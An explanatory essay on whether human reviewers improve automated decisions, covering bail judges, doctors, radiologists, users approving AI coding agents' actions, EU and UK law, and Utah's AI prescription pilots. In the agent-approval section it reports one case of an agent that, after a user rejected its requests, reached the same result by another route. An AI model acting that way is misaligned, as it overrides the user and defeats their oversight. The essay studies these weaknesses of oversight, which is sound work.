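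Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Because cases are assigned at random, both judges see the same mix of people. The researcher takes the 90 whom the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and has an algorithm detain the ten it rates as riskiest. The researcher then compares the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 fail to return, its selections were better than the strict judge's, and nobody had to guess how a detained person would have behaved. The method cannot cover the ten whom the lenient judge detained, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions for defendants like these.

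"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. The additional defendants detained by stricter judges came from all levels of predicted risk, not just the highest. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime (mostly failures to appear) by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent.

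Inconsistency seems to explain part of the gap. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime. In the pooled lens-model studies, models of people's judgments likewise outperformed the people they imitated. The judges also did worse because they gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

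The algorithm existed only in the simulation, so these judges were not overriding it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who received a real algorithm's recommendations and could depart from them. Their study also relied on random assignment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm.

With so few judges, some could have done better by luck. But the researchers also collected facts from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state. These facts helped them predict the decisions of the better judges but not those of the worse ones, which luck would not explain. The better judges were less likely to release defendants who had aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address,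 although such an address is a weak predictor of how a defendant will behave. The two groups had similar extra information but used different parts of it.

A study of sentencing in Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac found less favourable reasons for judges' departures from advice. Judges were more lenient than the recommendation towards some defendants because of their age, marital status or employment, and gave longer sentences to Black defendants. To simulate what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations, Stevenson and Doleac used the simple solution described above, assuming that jailed offenders would have behaved like released ones with the same score. Their estimate that reoffending would have risen slightly is therefore less reliable than the results from random assignment.

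The best evidence on whether risk scores change outcomes comes from a randomised trial of 1,891 cases, analysed by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American score based on nine factors. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates for predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. If the two groups were about equal in size, and about 30 per cent of defendants reoffended, the trial could have missed a difference of up to about four percentage points.

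In the same trial, the recommendations alone made more errors than unaided judges did and were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail. A judge who overrode 30 per cent of them may therefore have had good reason to. Kleinberg and colleagues used a much more sophisticated algorithm, and the judges would have done better to follow it. The override formula implies that a judge can be right to override one system often and another rarely.

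### Testing whether experts know something extra

All these comparisons measure who predicts better. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Rohan Alur and colleagues devised a test of whether experts use private information, regardless of how well they predict overall. They applied it to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018.

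Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which a doctor can ask about. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. The test then works as follows:

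1. Find pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, or values as close as possible.
2. Count how many of the doctors' decisions on these patients were wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision the doctor made about the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times (the researchers did so 1,000 times).
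5. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions were at least as good as the real ones.

If doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine facts, it makes no difference which of two patients with the same nine facts they admit, and the real decisions should be about as good as the shuffled ones. If the real decisions are nearly always better, the doctors must have been using other information.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, only 44 were informative. In the rest, the doctors admitted both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In 42 of the informative pairs, the doctor had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other one home. In the other two, the doctor had done the reverse. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance (p < 0.001), so no algorithm that uses only those nine facts could reproduce everything the doctors knew.

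The doctors' overall accuracy was nevertheless poor compared with some simple rules based on the score:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Patients needing hospital who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

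The most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed the hospital, which no doctor would accept. The rule that admits anyone who scores above 0 is a fairer comparison, because it catches the same share of serious cases as the doctors did. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctors correctly sent home about 30 more than this rule. The rule with a cut-off of 1 would have sent home about 50 more than the doctors, but it would have missed perhaps four more serious cases. The doctors did have extra knowledge, but it did not make them clearly better than the score.

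Selective outcomes are less of a problem here than in bail cases. The hospitals could see whether discharged patients came back, and a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. But the test assumes that admission does not affect the outcome, and it might. A patient in the hospital has more opportunity to receive an urgent procedure than a similar patient at home. That would make admitted patients look sicker even if the doctors had chosen them at random, so some of the 42 pairs may not reflect the doctors' knowledge.

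The benefits office could run the same test on claims it later audits in full. It would pair claimants whose data look identical to the software, then check whether the official tends to grant the right claim in each pair. If she does, the office should find out what she knows before it automates her job.

### Knowledge that does not change the decision

Even a reviewer who passes this test may not improve the system's decisions. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a reviewer's knowledge is useful only if it moves the estimated risk across the point where a different decision becomes better. Suppose a phone call raises the chance that a refusal is wrong from 10 to 40 per cent. The official has learned a lot, but if wrongful refusals and wrongful grants are equally bad, she should still confirm the refusal. If a wrongful refusal does three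 times as much harm, she should override whenever the chance is above 25 per cent, so the phone call changes the decision.

Shah and colleagues define the value of consulting a person as the average loss from keeping the software's decision after hearing what the person knows. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When false alarms and missed conditions counted equally, consulting a radiologist tended to be most valuable in the cases where the radiologist added most to the software's predictions. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed condition, consulting the radiologist had no value in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of X-rays on which radiologist and software disagreed most, about 97 per cent of the software's decisions should have stayed as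 they were.

These estimates depend on one model and invented costs, and they assume that someone combines the two opinions correctly, which the radiologists who double-counted their X-rays did not do. The general point is still useful to an office with limited time for review. Reviewing a file on which the official strongly disagrees with the software may be a poor use of her time if no plausible fact would justify an override, while a single phone call might decide a borderline file.

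### Approving the actions of AI agents

Software developers now review automated decisions dozens or hundreds of times a day when they use AI coding agents, which write programs and carry out actions such as running commands and deleting files. Many agents stop before such an action and ask the user to approve or reject it. The developer's role is the same as the benefits official's, but the developer has seconds to make each decision.

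Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93 per cent, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. Anthropic takes the second figure as a sign that many users click without reading, and points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes.

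An approval rate cannot show this by itself, because it depends on how many of the actions deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 100 of them are dangerous. Three very different reviewers could all approve 97 per cent:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions rejected, out of 100 | Safe actions rejected, out of 9,900 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous action | 100 | 200 | 97% |
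| Catches about one in seven | 14 | 286 | 97% |
| Rejects at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |

The difference between plans and single actions is just as ambiguous. People may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may be an ordinary step towards a better plan.

Measuring the quality of review requires knowing which actions were bad, so Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it, which is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97 per cent. Anthropic does not say how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3 per cent of them, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, better than chance but well below the 1.5 of the imaginary officials.

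The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and missed 116, of which the testers caught only six. The software also caught nearly all of the few commands the testers noticed, so keeping the testers as a second check would have added almost nothing.

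Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Few of the earlier experiments lasted long enough to show such a decline. Some of the decline may reflect who the testers were, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. But fading attention would also produce this pattern, and the decline means that the same command could get a different answer depending on when it appeared.

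Reviewers did much better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve an agent's actions one at a time allowed 96 of the 238 that went beyond their instructions and blocked the other 60 per cent. Each participant faced seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one. People may look harder when bad requests are common, though the tasks and participants also differed.

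At work, people seem to choose what to review closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This could be careless, or it could be sensible if the action is harmless, such as reading a file that contains nothing secret. More worryingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

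Interviews and usage records suggest that approvals mean different things to different users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from greater trust. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on a study of millions of interactions, says that experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but also interrupt it more often. Such users would seem to approve everything, but they may be watching closely and stepping in when something looks wrong.

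Rejecting a request doesn't always stop an agent either. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. In such cases, a log may record a successful override even though the agent later did what the user had tried to prevent.

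## Rules for human review and tests of ways to improve it

A developer reviews a coding agent's commands because the software pauses for approval, while a benefits official may review refusals because the law restricts fully automated decisions. Rules for human review vary in how much they require of the reviewer, and they rarely require proof that the reviewer can do it.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

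Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Under those two exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

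If an official takes a real part in the decision, it is no longer "solely" automated and the ban does not apply. The article does not specify how large that part must be. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend.

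The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a company call automation necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' later compromise text dropped the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 and still have to agree a final text with the European Parliament.

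The EU's AI Act goes into more detail about the reviewer. Under Article 14, as adopted in 2024, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or stop the system.

A separate article tells organisations that use such systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI that a public authority uses to assess eligibility for benefits is on the Act's high-risk list. (Software that only applies rules written by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, but the GDPR still covers it.)

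These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply to systems on that list from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates, partly because technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management.

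The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 and defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office advises that, for their involvement to be meaningful, reviewers should take an active part instead of routinely applying the recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and weigh it against all the available data and any other relevant factors.

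### What these rules take for granted

Article 22 protects the claimant only if the official's involvement changes some of the results. The EDPS says it is a mistake to assume that no automated decision-making takes place if a person supervises the system. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

Several experiments have in effect tested the abilities in Article 14. Radiologists who knew that their AI used only the X-ray still counted the image twice, most doctors did not mention without prompting that an AI was failing, and fact-checkers relied too much on verdicts with low confidence scores. In each case people had the relevant information and failed to act on it. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible but sets no minimum hit rate, so a provider could meet the design duties in full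 and still have customers whose reviewers catch few errors.

The British guidance assumes that reviewers judge better when they consider everything. But considering everything gives the official more cues, and the pooled studies found poorer matching when judges had more than three. The instruction to look beyond the software's own data is sounder, because private information comes from outside that data. An office could follow this instruction without lengthening the file, for example by having the official phone the claimant.

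Other assumptions on the EDPS list concern the system and the employer. One is that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person. But software may not recognise an unusual case, and even if it does, it needs an explicit mechanism for passing the case on. Another is that reviewers have the authority to decide. But a reviewer may fear the consequences of a wrong override, or feel unqualified to challenge a complex calculation.

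The EDPS supports its list with well-known failures. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how it was applied. Such cases show that oversight can fail, but the EDPS picked them because it did fail, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. Its example of automation bias is weaker. Police officers in Durham frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, but careful officers would also frequently agree with a good tool.

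The assumption that people and machines work better together has been tested much more thoroughly. In the pooled experiments, combinations usually did worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. The assumption therefore holds for some offices but not as a general rule, and an office can find out whether it holds there only by measuring.

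### Green's case for institutional oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposes making that measurement a condition of using the software. The paper surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some of the 41 policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human input.

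Green's first objection is that most research, as he reads it, suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. His second is that the policies therefore make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because it can point to the human check, and shift blame for bad decisions from the agency or the vendor to a junior employee. In the benefits office, the official would be blamed for a wrong refusal that she had four minutes to consider.

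He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify it in writing, with evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned form of review works. The public must then be able to examine that justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. Adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates basic rights or is badly suited to the decision. He does not conclude that governments should never use algorithms, or that they should let algorithms decide alone.

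Later evidence weakens Green's general claim but strengthens the case for his remedy. Law students reviewing default judgments in Los Angeles were more accurate with an AI assistant, and the forecasters and planners who made large, well-founded changes often improved on their software. But success depended so much on the task, the display and the reviewer's private information that an agency learns very little from a rule requiring "a human" and would learn much more from evidence about its own arrangement.

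To estimate a hit rate to within about 10 percentage points, an agency needs to see what reviewers do with roughly 100 known errors. If its software gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong, the agency would have to audit about 5,000 files in full to find 100 errors, though it could plant errors instead. A small council might not manage this alone, but several councils that use the same software could share a test, provided their reviewers work under similar conditions. The public approval in Green's proposal is itself untested. It could improve the choice of algorithms, or it could become a formality like the reviews it is meant to replace.

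### Accountability, appeal and dignity

A rule requiring human review could be worth keeping even if reviewers corrected nothing, because there are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Green himself describes several. Officials such as judges and social workers get their legitimacy partly from being able to respond to individual circumstances. Some decisions involve ethical judgement that a fixed formula cannot supply. People also tend to find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them, and automated systems often give them no notice of a decision and no real way to challenge it.

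Suppose an official's review has no net effect on accuracy because she overturns one correct refusal for every wrongful refusal she fixes. A claimant might still prefer that system to a fully automated one, because someone has looked at the circumstances and can be asked to explain the result. An employer or court can also hold a person responsible in ways that make no sense for software.

But a claimant gets few of these benefits from an official who confirms a refusal in four minutes without speaking to anyone. A fair appeal needs someone who listens to the claimant's reasons and has the power to act on them, but it does not require a person to have approved the original refusal. Accountability depends on whether anyone answers for the whole system, including its thresholds. The argument from dignity supports giving every refused claimant a proper conversation much more strongly than it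 supports checking every file.

Discretion can also make decisions less fair. Green describes a conflict, familiar in the study of public services, between treating everyone alike and responding to each case. If an official refuses a claim in March and grants it in April with nothing new in the file, the claimant has had human attention but not equal treatment. Even if human review is defended on grounds of dignity, therefore, reviewers still need to be reasonably consistent.

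### More than one reviewer

Averaging is the best-understood way to reduce random error, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain for numerical estimates. Averaging helps less when both estimates come from the same person. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that people who answered a factual question twice in a row and averaged their guesses gained about a tenth as much as from averaging with someone else's guess. When they made the second guess three weeks later, they gained about a third as much. An office that wants to average estimates should therefore use different people, or at least wait before asking the same person again.

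For yes-or-no decisions, an office needs a rule for combining votes, and the choice of rule matters more than the number of reviewers. Take the earlier example, in which the software gets 10 per cent of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer has a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If reviewers err independently of each other, the results are:

| Rule for overriding | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Change in accuracy |
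|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50 | 90 | −4.0 points |
| Either of two reviewers can override | 75 | 171 | −9.6 points |
| Two reviewers must both agree | 25 | 9 | +1.6 points |
| Majority of three | 50 | 25 | +2.5 points |

A majority of three catches no more errors than one reviewer here, but it removes most of the false alarms. Letting either of two people override sounds like the safer arrangement, and it is the worst of the four for accuracy. (It could still be right where a missed error is far more harmful than a false alarm.)

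Real reviewers share misconceptions and find the same files hard, so the gains would be smaller, though they can still be large. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, taking a majority vote raised accuracy on the difficult sentences by about nine points, more than any display in the study did. However, several people had to check each sentence.

### Scoring a few chosen facts

An office can also reduce random error by standardizing how reviewers use the evidence. Reviewers rate a short list of facts separately, and a formula adds up the ratings. A model of the judge does something similar with weights inferred from past decisions, but Dawes's 1979 paper on "improper" linear models showed that the weights need not be derived from data and that giving each fact the same weight often works.

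In one of his examples, 80 people predicted the grades of graduate students from ten facts about each. Their average accuracy was 0.33, while adding up the ten facts with equal weights gave 0.60. In another, an admissions committee's ratings of students had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's opinion of them some years later, while an equal-weight sum of a test score, earlier grades and the quality of the previous university reached 0.48. The second comparison is unfair to the committee, which had already used its ratings to choose the students. The admitted students therefore had similar ratings, which lowers the correlation. The 80 judges had no part in admissions, so the first comparison is the more reliable guide to the size of the effect.

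Equal weights work because people usually know which facts point in which direction, and the exact weights matter less when the facts overlap. They would work badly for the benefits office if one fact, such as the employer's payroll figure, should outweigh all the rest. Goldsberry's students also applied an equal-weight rule much less consistently when short of time, so software or a form should do the adding up.

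A reviewer could use a short list to check whether the payroll figure matches the one the software used, whether the threshold is current, and whether any job on the tax record has ended. The last item brings in private information, which a score based only on the software's data would leave out. But the reviewer might stop noticing anything that isn't on the list.

### Answering before seeing the recommendation

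If the official writes down her own decision before seeing the software's advice, the advice cannot influence that decision. Deciding first reduced the harm from wrong advice in Agudo and colleagues' experiment, and it removed the disadvantage of seeing a formula's weights in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study of apartment prices.

Results from doctors who read heart recordings are evidence against relying on having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer. When the AI was failing completely, the doctors who had answered first scored 13 points lower than the others, perhaps because disagreeing with the AI had made them doubt themselves. A benefits official who had heard that her software was very accurate might start to doubt herself too.

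People can also stick too firmly to their first answer, as they did in the datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues analysed. Answering before seeing the system's advice therefore seems to protect people against automation bias but also to make them miss some good advice. Whether it helps overall depends on whether the person or the system is more often right.

Recording the official's first answers is useful even if it doesn't improve her decisions, because the office can see how accurate she is without the software, how often she changes her answer to match it, and whether she does so at the right times. The office could also send a second official only the cases where the first answer differs from the software's. The second official would see both answers without knowing which came from the software.

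### Planting known errors

When errors are rare, people miss a larger share of them. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. The experiments on approving AI agents' actions fit this pattern, since people caught a much larger share of bad actions when each person faced seven than when each faced one, though the tasks were different.

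A manager could therefore add files with known errors to the official's queue. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold afterwards, when targets were rare and feedback had stopped. They also found that making targets rare mainly shifted people's threshold and did not reduce their sensitivity. If that holds for benefits files, planted errors would make the official more willing to override but no better at recognising mistakes.

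Planted files can also lead an official to overturn more correct decisions. Suppose the software gets one decision in a hundred wrong, and the official has a sensitivity of 1.5. If planted files lead her to use the threshold that suits an error rate of one in ten, she will catch about 2 of the 10 real errors in 1,000 files and overturn about 13 correct decisions. Planting files is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about six times as bad as a false alarm, unless it also keeps her attentive enough to raise her sensitivity.

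Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. If the official catches 10 of 20, her hit rate is probably between 27 and 73 per cent, an imprecise estimate but much better than none. The office also needs to include correct files whose answers it knows, or it will reward her for overriding everything. It must remove the planted files before they affect a real claimant.

### Sending only some cases to people

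The remaining remedy is to use reviewers only where they are likely to help. In the fact-checking study, this was up to 3.6 points more accurate than letting the assistant decide every sentence.

This remedy misses errors that the software makes with high confidence. Suppose it decides 900 files with high confidence and gets 18 wrong, and decides 100 with low confidence and gets 40 wrong. An official who sees only the low-confidence files can catch at most 40 of the 58 errors, however skilled she is. Checking a random sample of the high-confidence decisions would at least show that some of them are wrong.

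Utah has tried such a division with prescriptions. Since October 2025 it has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors still checked everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to doctors. The doctors thought 31 per cent of those referrals, or about 9 per cent of all requests, were overly cautious.

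Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would save doctors' time, but it also risks approving some of the 193 requests that the doctors agreed needed a person. Whether the time saved justifies that risk depends on how much harm a wrong renewal would cause. In an early update, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the reported disagreements between the system and its supervising clinicians as no worse than "minor-to-moderate" risk.

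### An acne pilot in Utah

Renewing a prescription is simpler than writing a new one. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The pilot has three stages of physician review. The AI can prescribe only a few skin treatments, and fixed rules block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected.

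Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Physicians then review prescriptions every week after the AI has issued them, and in the last stage they check a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) adds that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second up to 500. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead gives daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.)

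Suppose each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription and the physicians reviewing them find no errors. If the error rate were p and the physicians caught every error, the chance of finding none would be (1−p)^100. This falls to 5 per cent when p is 2.95 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate. If the physicians catch only a share h of the errors, the chance becomes (1−p·h)^100, and the upper limit is 2.95 per cent divided by h. If they catch half, the limit is 5.9 per cent.

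| Reviews with no errors found | Upper limit, perfect reviewers | Upper limit, reviewers who catch half | Upper limit, reviewers who catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | none |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.4% |

The last column uses the hit rate of Anthropic's testers, which is probably too pessimistic for a doctor looking at a patient's face. Having two physicians should lower the limit. If each independently catches half the errors and either can stop a prescription, together they catch three-quarters, and the limit after 100 clean reviews is 3.9 per cent. If they tend to miss the same errors, the limit stays close to 5.9 per cent.

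The table shows that the number of reviews in the pilot can overstate how informative they are. Five hundred reviews by people who catch 13.6 per cent of errors are less informative than 100 by perfect reviewers. To estimate which column of the table applies to the pilot, the state could plant 20 wrong prescriptions in the first stage and withdraw them before they reach a pharmacy.

To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time, among other conditions. A physician who approved every prescription without reading it would help the AI pass. If a single careful physician mistakenly disputed 5 per cent of sound prescriptions, a faultless AI would miss the target in almost four out of ten batches of 100. Even a genuine pass leaves doubt about the long-run disagreement rate, because five disagreements in 100 are compatible with a rate of about 10 per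 cent.

Whether the Doctronic results meet a 95 per cent agreement target depends on how agreement is defined. The first physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals, while either the first physician or a second one agreed with 97 per cent. But a second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 5 per cent of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI only about 86 per cent of the time.

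The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but it also means that much of the 9 per cent may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. Showing the same doctors some of the same cases a few weeks later, with the same recommendation, would show how much of it comes from individual doctors being inconsistent.

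In the last stage of the acne pilot, a 10 per cent sample can do little for individual patients. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong, the sample will contain an average of one wrong prescription. A reviewer who catches half the errors would find none in about 61 per cent of months. If the AI writes only 100 prescriptions, the sample of ten is nearly useless for estimating the error rate.

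Utah's arrangement meets several of Green's demands. The state publishes its agreements with companies, has outside clinicians examine proposals and requires evidence before it relaxes supervision. It also avoids leaving responsibility vague, because every prescription carries a named physician's licence and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for harm. But it has fallen short on public approval before launch. The medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and called for its suspension in April 2026. The state then set up a working group with the board.

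The acne pilot also has ways to find errors without relying on a reviewer's attention. Patients can reach a physician at any hour, and a physician must review every reported side effect. If one is severe, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review of every prescription. These reports will reveal harmful creams, such as one that burns the skin, sooner than ineffective ones, because a patient whose acne persists may stop using the app without reporting the problem.
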